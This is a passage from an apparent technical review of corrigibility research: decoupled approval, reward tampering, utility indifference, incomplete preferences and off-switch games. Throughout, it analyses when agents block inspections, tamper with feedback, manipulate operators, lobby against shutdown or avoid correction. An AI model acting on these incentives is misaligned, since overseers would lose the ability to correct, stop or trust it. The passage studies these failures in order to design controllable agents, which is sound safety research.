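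They do this by counting drinks only when a human has checked the attendee's ID. Serving an adult then gains 1 point and serving a minor loses 1. The human has already corrected any wrong wristband, so the robot gains nothing at the bar from having given one out. The robot usually cannot tell whether a check took place, but it acts as if one had, because otherwise the drink does not affect its score. It therefore trusts the wristband. If it gave a wristband to someone who looked adult and received no fine, the probability that a human has checked this person and found them to be an adult is only 2/299. That still makes serving slightly better than refusing, which is worth 0.

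The method works only if the robot cannot affect whether a human checks or the attendee's true age. A checked adult must end up with a wristband, and a checked minor without one, whatever the robot does at the door. Whether the robot later serves a drink must be independent of these events. There must also always be some chance that a check took place. If the robot knew that nobody had checked an attendee, serving and refusing would both be worth 0 at the bar, and the wristband would no longer affect its choice.

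Evaluators could do something similar with secret audits. Suppose they audit a random 5% of finished jobs, which the agent cannot prevent, multiply the scores of those jobs by 20, and ignore the quality of all the others. The agent can then expect 10 points for a sound job and 0 for a faulty one, just as it would from an inspection. Blocking the ordinary inspection has no effect on that expected score except to take off 1 point. The evaluators don't have to estimate what a blocked inspection would have found, and the ordinary inspections can still stop faulty jobs.

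Evaluators have to keep the audits secure and unpredictable. If the agent could tell which jobs would escape an audit, it would have no reason to do those jobs well. If it could also block the audits, and a missing audit counted as a pass, it would again benefit from blocking them.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to train a program on human feedback that it can tamper with. At each step the program chooses two actions independently, using the same policy. It performs one and submits the other to a supervisor, who says how good it would be. The program learns only from that judgment.

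Suppose a supervisor gives 6 points for allowing an inspection and 0 for blocking it, but actually blocking the inspection adds 10 to whatever feedback the program receives. An ordinary program gets 6 for allowing and 10 for blocking, so it learns to block. Now suppose a decoupled program performs each action half the time, regardless of which action it submits for feedback. Tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either submitted action, so allowing gets 11 and blocking gets 5. The difference is still 6, so the program learns to allow the inspection. The added amount also drops out of the average update in the paper's proof, because it is the same whichever action the program submitted.

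Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world in which agents collect apples for points. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so an agent can alter the feedback by pushing a block. In their main task, a standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average of 1.0 points from apples. Two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and collected 13.7 and 11.9 points. An agent that learned from feedback it could not tamper with also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, and collected 14.8 points. Penalising detected tampering did not help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

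The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or estimate what the spoiled feedback would have been, but must be able to judge actions that the program never carries out. The experiment did not test whether people can do this, because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards.

The proof also assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every submitted action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may specifically raise the feedback on themselves, as when an agent bribes a supervisor to approve of bribery. Suppose blocking the inspection adds 20 points, but only to the feedback on blocking. If the program blocks half the time, the average feedback on blocking is 10, compared with 6 for allowing, and the program learns to block. If it blocks only a tenth of the time, the average is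 2 and it learns to allow. Decoupling might therefore still work if the program rarely tries such actions early in training.

### When the agent can change its own reward

An agent may also be able to change the reward function that scores it. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. The designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the function initially rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

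One solution has the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from a future change to that function. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function will always guide it. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it eventually collects diamonds as intended.

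Another design, which resembles the policy counterfactual, has the agent maximise the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this function would reward diamonds. The prediction is reliable only if the user's corrections work the same way in the real and imagined cases. If the safe policy kept the agent away from the user, the imagined function would still reward rocks. Even with a good safe policy, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy, such as a response to harm the agent has actually done.

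Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat feedback as evidence of what people intended. Such an agent gains nothing from feedback that it knows it has spoiled. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how likely each kind of feedback is under each possible intention. The designer must specify those likelihoods, and may get them wrong. The equivalent mistake in the running case would be to treat "no fault reported" as a pass even if nobody inspected the job, which would make blocking worth 9 again. Even without such a mistake, an agent that wants better evidence may go too far to get it, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user.

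If an agent can falsify what the reward function observes, the designer can base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead. An agent that has found a fault would still believe the job is faulty after blocking the inspector, so blocking would not raise its score. The agent's beliefs would give the evaluators the information they lack when they fall back on the average result, but the evaluators would have to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose a program stores 90% confidence that a job is sound as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the numbers. A reward function that still treats the first number as the chance that the job is sound would then give 9 points to a job the agent thinks is 90% likely to be faulty.

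## Utility indifference and compensation for being stopped

Evaluators can also make blocking pointless by raising the agent's score for a stopped job to match the score for a completed one. In the running case, a job that the inspection stops would then score 10 instead of 0. The agent gets 10 if it allows the inspection, whatever the inspector finds, and 9 if it blocks the inspection, so allowing it is better even for an agent that knows its job is faulty. The evaluators don't have to catch blockers or work out what a blocked inspection would have found.

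This is utility indifference, and the extra 10 points are the agent's compensation. The points are only numbers in a computer program's calculation, whereas a human contractor would want real money for a faulty job.

### How much a stop should be worth

Soares and colleagues study the problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. An ordinary utility function applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown function applies if somebody does. The programmers may have made mistakes in the ordinary function, which is why they want a button. They need to combine the two functions so as to meet five requirements:

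1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises the ordinary function.

Suppose that shutting down after a press is worth a fixed amount *s*. Let *v* be what the agent scores if it behaves normally and nobody presses the button, and let *n* be the probability that nobody does. The agent can also manipulate the programmers, which lowers *v* by *c* and raises *n* by *δ*. Its expected gain from manipulation is

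*δ*(*v* − *c* − *s*) − *nc*.

The first term is the gain from the added chance of scoring *v* − *c* instead of *s*. The second is what the agent loses by manipulating when nobody would have pressed the button. Manipulation therefore benefits the agent if *s* is below *v* − *c* − *nc*/*δ*, which is Theorem 1 in the paper. In the running example, this threshold is 10 − 1 − 0.6/0.4 = 7.5, as found earlier.

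Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If *s* is high enough, the agent will give up some of its score to make a press more likely. In the running case, an agent that could plant a fault by losing 1 point would do so if a stopped job scored more than about 11.7.

The safe range is narrower for an agent that has checked its work. If it knows of a fault, it blocks unless a stopped job scores at least 9. If it knows the job is sound, it plants a fault if a stopped job scores more than 11. The range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating, and if it loses nothing, the only safe score for a stopped job is 10.

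A simulation in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) shows the same pattern. An agent runs a car factory and scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps the public presses a button to end petrol production, and from then on each petrol car scores −2. The agent can divert a tenth of its capacity to lobbying for an earlier or later press. With these scores, it lobbies for delay. Holtman then varied how much each electric car scores after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it does not lobby.

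The payoff for being stopped also has to change with the agent's prospects. If the next job is worth 30 and being stopped still scores 10, allowing the inspection is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 and blocking it is worth 29, so the agent gains by blocking.

### Armstrong's construction

The idea of a payoff that adjusts itself goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard who will blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives, but an AI that didn't care whether they went off would probably leave them alone, because that plan is simpler. To make the AI indifferent, the designers must be able to edit its utility function, but they don't have to understand it or define betrayal.

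Let *u* be the original utility function and *X* the event that the agent should be indifferent to. Take a group *E* of possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when *X* either happens or doesn't. Call the worlds where it happens *E*₁ and the others *E*₀, and write *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) for the average utility in each, weighted by probability. The designer wants to add a constant *k* to the worlds in *E*₁ so that the two averages match:

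*U*(*E*₁) + *k* = *U*(*E*₀), so *k* = *U*(*E*₀) − *U*(*E*₁).

The new utility function *v* is therefore

*v* = *u* if *X* does not happen,

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀) if *X* happens.

It takes only a few lines to prove that the agent has no stake in the probability of *X*. The average of *v* over *E*₁ is *U*(*E*₁) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀) = *U*(*E*₀). The average over *E*₀ is also *U*(*E*₀), because *v* equals *u* there. If *X* has probability *p*, the expected value of *v* is

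*p* *U*(*E*₀) + (1 − *p*) *U*(*E*₀) = *U*(*E*₀),

which does not contain *p*. The agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it.

The formula needs some worlds in which *X* could have happened but didn't. In the running case, an inspection always stops a faulty job, so there is nothing to compare a stopped job with, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong solves this by making *X* depend on something like a quantum measurement, which has a fixed probability and an outcome the agent cannot know in advance. For example, the evaluators could let one stop order in a thousand fail at random. A faulty job scores 0 if the order works and 10 if it fails, so the correction adds 10 to every stopped job. The failed orders add 0.4 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.008 to the evaluators' expected loss on each job.

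Soares and colleagues use a similar correction in their three-step model. After the shutdown button is pressed, the correction adds the utility the agent would have expected from its ordinary function without a press, and subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown function. The correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still shuts down. Before the press, each action is worth exactly what the ordinary function would give if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as if nobody ever will.

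*Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017), a later restatement, treats every scheme of this kind as compensation for accepting a change. The agent receives a reward equal to the difference between what it expected before the change and what it expects afterwards, by its own valuation.

### The agent stops caring about faults

Suppose again that the agent can work more carefully, which lowers its score by 1 point but cuts the chance of a fault from 40% to 10%.

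| The agent's choice | Expected score without compensation | Expected score with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, inspection allowed | 6 | 10 |
| Careful work, inspection allowed | 8 | 9 |
| Ordinary work, inspection blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Careful work, inspection blocked | 8 | 8 |

With compensation, the agent lets the inspector in but no longer works carefully, because a stopped job scores as well as a completed one. The inspector then stops about 400 of every 1,000 jobs instead of 100. Full fire insurance similarly gives a homeowner less reason to buy a smoke alarm.

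The evaluators could score a stopped job up to 1 point lower, but an agent that knows of a fault will block the stop if a stopped job scores less than 9. Careful work prevents 30 stops in every 100 jobs, so it gains the agent at most 0.3 points per job, but doing it takes away 1 point. A better lock would let the evaluators lower the score further. If blocking took away 5 points, a stopped job could score 5.5, and careful work would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.5 − 1 = 8.55, compared with 8.2 for ordinary work. The evaluators could also reward care directly, say with 2 points for completing a checklist, if they can see whether the agent did it.

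### Side benefits of avoiding the button

Armstrong's proof covers the probability of a stop, but not other effects of the agent's conduct. Many inspections interrupt the work, so an agent may gain more than it loses by blocking one. Suppose it scores 10 points if it allows the inspection. If blocking gains it 1.5 points and loses it 1, it scores 10.5 by blocking. Holtman found the same problem in the car factory. A corrected agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if doing so raised production by 1%.

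*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent avoids its shutdown button. The agent takes orders from a person and always obeys an order to shut down, but it can receive that order only in certain states. There is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. Under a naive version of indifference, the agent receives for shutting down the reward it would otherwise expect from that point on. If avoiding the button would reduce its reward by a trivial amount, the agent goes where the button works and lets the person shut it down. If avoiding the button would add a trivial amount, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button. The person then loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, when the most they can ever gain is 2.

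The designer could raise the compensation to match the alternative route exactly, but Carey points out that this leaves the agent's choice undefined. If the agent had to defer to the person whenever two options tied, it would defer wherever it could affect the chance of shutdown, which would leave it little autonomy.

Holtman proposes making the button hard to disable. The agent would keep its ordinary goal only as long as it receives regular permission messages signed with a secret key. People would stop the agent by no longer sending the messages, and the agent would have to steal the key or break the encryption to forge one. This reduces the problem to ordinary security, and forging a message has to be difficult enough to outweigh any side benefit the agent might find in doing so.

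### Neglecting the button and managing the news

An indifferent agent will not give up anything to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it will not if doing so takes any effort.

Suppose software that halts the machines has a utility of 10 if the button is not pressed and 0 if it is, while software that ignores the button has utilities of 10.01 and −1,000. After a press, the correction adds 10 to the first, for a total of 10, and 1,010.01 to the second, for a total of 10.01. The agent chooses the second because the correction offsets the entire loss caused by ignoring the button. For the same reason, it has no incentive to make sure that the agents it builds obey shutdown commands, so the scheme fails the fourth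 requirement.

It can also fail the second and third. In another example from the paper, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

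Armstrong's formula avoids this problem if the coin lands before *X* is settled. It compares only worlds with the same history, so an agent stopped after tails gets what it would have got if it had not been stopped, which is 0.

The compensation also depends on the agent's own estimates. If an agent could persuade itself that unstopped jobs score 15, a stopped job would score 15 too. The agent would then gain by corrupting its estimates and getting stopped. A designer could calculate the compensation separately, but the two estimates might differ. If the designer's figure is 8 and the agent expects 10, an agent that knows of a fault gets 8 by allowing the inspection and 9 by blocking it.

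### When indifference is enough

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference works under four conditions. By "works" they mean that the agent is weakly shutdown instructable: it keeps the person overseeing it vigilant, it obeys the shutdown requests that actually arise, and shutting it down does no harm on average. The conditions are:

1. If the agent pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can on the assumption that nobody will ask it to shut down, the person stays vigilant.
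2. After doing so, it is still able to obey a request.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

The first two conditions assume away much of the problem. For example, an agent that has built machines with no off switch does not meet the second.

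Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, removes the need for the second condition. The agent plans for two imagined cases, one in which something outside its control makes the person request shutdown and one in which something outside its control prevents the request. It gains nothing by influencing the request, but it still prepares to obey one, so it would write software that halts the machinery. Carey and Everitt show that the agent obeys even requests that would not normally arise, as long as it can obey and its best plan keeps the person vigilant and shutdown harmless.

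Neither scheme makes the agent keep the person informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator wants to shut the agent down half the time. The agent can manipulate the operator, which adds to its ordinary reward and can stop the operator from asking for shutdown. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator for that reward and then obey whatever the operator says. The operator's average payoff is −1/4, compared with 0 if they had shut the agent down every time.

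### Paying the agent to maintain its controls

Holtman's first correction works like the one in Soares and colleagues' model, and the agent calculates it when the button is pressed. With this correction, the factory agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars without lobbying. Holtman adds a second correction to give the agent a reason to look after its shutdown equipment.

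The agent still neglects what it will need after the press. In one simulation, it will lose its ability to build electric cars unless it gives up production of one car to protect that ability, and it does not do so. The second correction subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the new goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The penalty also applies in the imagined future without a press, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this correction, the agent gives up the car to protect its ability to build electric cars. If it builds a second assembly line, it also chooses one that can receive a stop signal.

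This also has gaps. A subagent that makes only petrol engines escapes the penalty, because the shutdown function counts finished cars. Holtman expects that agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents for other reasons, and therefore considers all five requirements met. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses actions that leave its reward function intact, and that neither the scores nor the laws of physics depend on which function it has. In Holtman's example of what can happen otherwise, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars to delete the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

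Later results also depend on what the agent can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising the total of a single reward function over time can meet all five requirements across a class of problems that includes an action for rewiring the reward. Holtman's assumptions exclude such rewiring. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal to meet every requirement except the fourth, and an extension that deals with the fourth.

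### Bad bets

An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it makes poor decisions when the outcome depends on whether it is stopped. Suppose the agent in the running case can accept a bet that gains 1 point if its job goes through and loses 100 if the inspection stops it. The bet loses 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 1 = 39.4 points on average. An indifferent agent accepts it, because a completed job now scores 11 and the compensation raises a stopped job to 11 as well. Holtman's agent similarly invests in a better petrol line one step before the button press, although it knows exactly when the press will come and never uses the line.

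A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that this conflict is hard to avoid. It considers two conditions, sensible betting and indifference. Sensible betting means that when two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score. Indifference means that the agent prefers an action that scores better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how either action affects the event's probability.

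In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges a small fee to carry a bet against his hosts.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Score if Northland wins | Score if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected score |
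|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

An agent that bets sensibly prefers the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Indifference also requires it to prefer the third row to the second and the first to the fourth, because in each case the preferred row scores 0.1 more whoever wins. These four preferences form a cycle, so no consistent agent can have them all.

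One commenter would give up sensible betting. An AI told to make people more intelligent might compare careful trials with a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI. If neither would lead to a shutdown, an agent that bets sensibly would prefer the virus. Another commenter would give up indifference, arguing that an agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. The post suggests looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways. This may be easy for a narrow agent, because its designer can keep it away from bets on its own shutdown, but an agent that makes long-term investments is placing such bets all the time.

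### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes an agent that has no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, and receives no compensation. Suppose an agent prefers running for a long time and earning $2 to running just as long and earning $1. If it were exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and the $1 outcome, it would prefer the $2 outcome to the shutdown, because any improvement breaks exact indifference. It would then have a reason to prevent the shutdown. If it were instead indifferent between the shutdown and the $2 outcome, it would prefer the shutdown to the $1 outcome and have a reason to cause one.

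The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often have gaps in their preferences. Someone may be unable to choose between careers as an accountant and a clown, and adding a dollar to either salary would not settle it. Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times.

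A second principle, Timestep Dominance, covers uncertain outcomes. The agent prefers one option to another if it does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. In Thornley's example, the agent can leave its button alone or block it:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% chance, scores 1 | 10% chance, scores 3 | 1.2 |
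| Block the button | 10% chance, scores 0 | 90% chance, scores 2 | 1.8 |

Blocking the button has the higher expected total, but leaving it alone scores 1 more no matter when the shutdown comes, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley expects this to hold generally, because resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. There may be exceptions when obstruction is a by-product. For example, an agent might build a lemonade stand on top of the button because that is the best place to sell lemonade.

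The principle also gives the right answer in the running case if we treat a stop as an early shutdown and assume that blocking occasionally fails. Allowing the inspection scores 10 if the job goes through and 0 if it doesn't, while blocking scores 9 and −1. The evaluators don't have to estimate anything. But careful work also scores 9 and −1, so the agent rejects it for the same reason. The agent treats both as giving up a point to make a stop less likely.

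Thornley accepts that agents of this kind will be reckless, and argues that any agent people can reliably shut down must be reckless. Such an agent, if it earns $1 by working and is unlikely to be shut down, will prefer to steal $2 even if that makes shutdown almost certain. The payoffs and chances of shutdown are the same if the agent can earn $2 by leaving its shutdown button alone when shutdown is likely, or $1 by disabling the button. An agent that considers only those payoffs and chances cannot refuse to steal without also choosing to disable the button. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it so that stealing itself lowers its score. In the running case, the evaluators would have to reward careful work directly, as they would under utility indifference.

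These agents handle some bets better. Timestep Dominance doesn't settle whether to accept the bet that pays 1 or costs 100, because each choice is better in one case. Thornley suggests that the agent could then choose the undominated option with the highest expected total, which means refusing the bet. But the impossibility result still applies. If the war's two outcomes corresponded to two shutdown times, the agent would reject both options worth 0.8 and be left with two worth 0.1.

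*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises another objection, that gaps in preferences tend to close. Suppose an agent prefers finishing valuable jobs to finishing minor ones but has no preference between finishing a job and being stopped. It could get the inspector to stop some minor jobs instead of an equal number of valuable ones. The rate of stops stays the same, but the evaluators no longer control which jobs they stop. Thornley replied that such trades can only fill gaps, not reverse a preference the agent already has. Because blocking uses resources, the agent already prefers not to block. Both this reply and Holtman's scheme depend on the assumption that blocking always uses resources.

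Thornley would train the gaps into an agent by having it make the same choice several times without memory of earlier attempts. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length of operation, so its best policy is to choose between lengths at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to choose this way in small grid worlds where they collect coins. The agents chose almost evenly between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length they chose.

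Thorstad objects that this measure hides a loss. In one grid, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but the specially trained agent often doesn't, and its loss can grow without limit as the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying leaves him richer whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The loss matters less if people, rather than the agent, decide how long the agent runs.

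Thorstad also doubts that an agent needs incomplete preferences to accept a shutdown. Thornley's theorems compare outcomes before anyone has asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that someone expects serious harm if the agent continues, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may then prefer to shut down. Thornley's case for incomplete preferences, however, starts from the worry that training may not produce such an agent.

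## Off-switch games and the value of being overruled

Thorstad's point that an agent can learn something from a shutdown request is the central idea of the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an agent that shares its human overseer's goals but does not know exactly what they are. Such an agent expects to do better if the overseer can overrule it, so nobody has to compensate it for being stopped.

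### Three choices

The agent has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, describe the plan to the person and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the agent off. The plan is worth *U* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, but the agent only assigns a probability to each possible value.

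Suppose the agent and the evaluators in the running case now share one payoff. A sound job is worth 10 and a faulty job that goes through is worth −20. The game leaves out the 1 point that blocking took off the agent's score.

| The agent's choice | Sound job (60%) | Faulty job (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without an inspection | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
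| Defer to the evaluators | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The proof that deferring is never worse is short. A rational person lets the plan go ahead if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so deferring always yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Going ahead yields *U* and switching off yields 0, so neither can ever beat deferring. If the agent thinks that *U* could be positive and could also be negative, deferring is strictly better on average. Its advantage over the next best choice is

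Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is the benefit the agent would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by going ahead. They are 6 and 8 in the running example, so Δ is 6.

The argument works only if the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. When the stop is random, the value of waiting is an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can never exceed the better of the two.

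### When the evaluators make mistakes

Suppose the evaluators make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the job is sound or faulty. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This falls to 0 when *e* is 3/7 (about 0.43). If the evaluators err more often than that, the agent switches itself off, which is safe but useless. An agent that is more confident in its work will obstruct the evaluators instead.

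| Chance of a fault, as the agent sees it | Highest error rate at which it defers | What it does above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 10% | 18% | Goes ahead without an inspection |
| 1% | 2% | Goes ahead without an inspection |
| 0% | 0% | Goes ahead without an inspection |

An agent that is certain its job is sound gets 10 by going ahead and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring. It is indifferent between the two if the evaluators never make mistakes, and it bypasses them if there is any chance that they will. People sometimes want this behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

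People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, the paper sets the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. If β is 10, the evaluators stop about 27% of sound jobs and let through about 12% of faulty ones, and deferring is worth 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the agent might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the agent's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models an agent that estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, this agent also needs some uncertainty to keep its off switch working.

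Designers cannot solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that asking doesn't lower the shared payoff. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this as one of three assumptions that can break the result when changed slightly. The other two are that the human is rational and that the game is played only once. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a framework in which an agent learns a person's goals by working with them. If a fault is 10% likely and the evaluators are perfect, deferring is worth 9 points and going ahead is worth 7, so the agent skips any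 inspection that would lower the shared payoff by more than 2 points.

Another condition is that the agent has no other way to learn what it needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might otherwise disable its switch, find out for itself and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the available sources of information and how well the agent judges its own uncertainty. In the running case, deferring is worth 4.6 if the evaluators err 10% of the time. Blocking the inspector is worth 5.3 if the agent can check the job itself with a 5% error rate. This would benefit the evaluators too if the agent's figures were right, but they cannot verify those figures independently.

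### When the agent is wrong about what people want

Suppose the agent believes a fault is 1% likely when the true probability is 40%, and the evaluators err 5% of the time. The agent expects 9.7 from going ahead and 9.4 from deferring, so it goes ahead. In fact, going ahead is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3. The agent makes this mistake even though it shares the evaluators' goals and reasons correctly, because its prior (what it believed before seeing any evidence) is wrong.

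Carey shows that an error in the reward function can have the same effect. In a simpler version of the example with the avoidable button, the agent can do a safe task worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. The sign error, again 10% likely, makes the agent read the −50 as 54. It then chooses the risky task whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Letting the person order a shutdown partway through does not help, because nothing the agent could learn from the order would make stopping look better. As before, the average loss exceeds anything the person could gain, so they would be better off not using the agent.

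If separate code forces the agent to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe task and shut down any agent that starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, as long as the agent cannot avoid receiving the order.

The theorem behind the off-switch game doesn't apply to these cases because it assumes that the agent correctly infers what the person wants. Carey points out that people need a shutdown button mainly in case something else in the design has gone wrong. A button that works only when the prior and the reward function are correct offers little protection.

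Testing the agent's predictions first may not reveal the error. One proposed safeguard has the agent follow orders for a trial period, then act on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. In Carey's counterexample, the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the agent always performs the bad one when it acts alone. It predicts every order correctly, passes the check and then does harm indefinitely. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

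Even an agent that learns correctly from its observations may learn too slowly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape they want. At one point, the correct shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the wrong shape allows it to go either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as they would alone, choosing at random between equally good moves. If it initially gives the correct shape a probability *b*, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* at 30%, the result is only 46%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. It does the same if the person puts the block on top. The person cannot correct any robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

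The remedy is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. The robot can then infer which shape a person wants from a block placed at the side, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this lets the person convey any goal in one move, whatever the robot believed before, but only in games where both players can work out which move stands for which goal.

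### When each side has private information

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove that assumption and find that even an agent with exactly the person's goals may do best not to defer.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent does not know which. The agent has code that works on only one of the versions, and she does not know which. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

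| Her system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, she learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, because she can then infer from a request that the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

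If the agent could tell her which code it had, it would not need to bypass her. She would then allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything it knows. If the agent knows everything the person knows, however, it never needs to defer.

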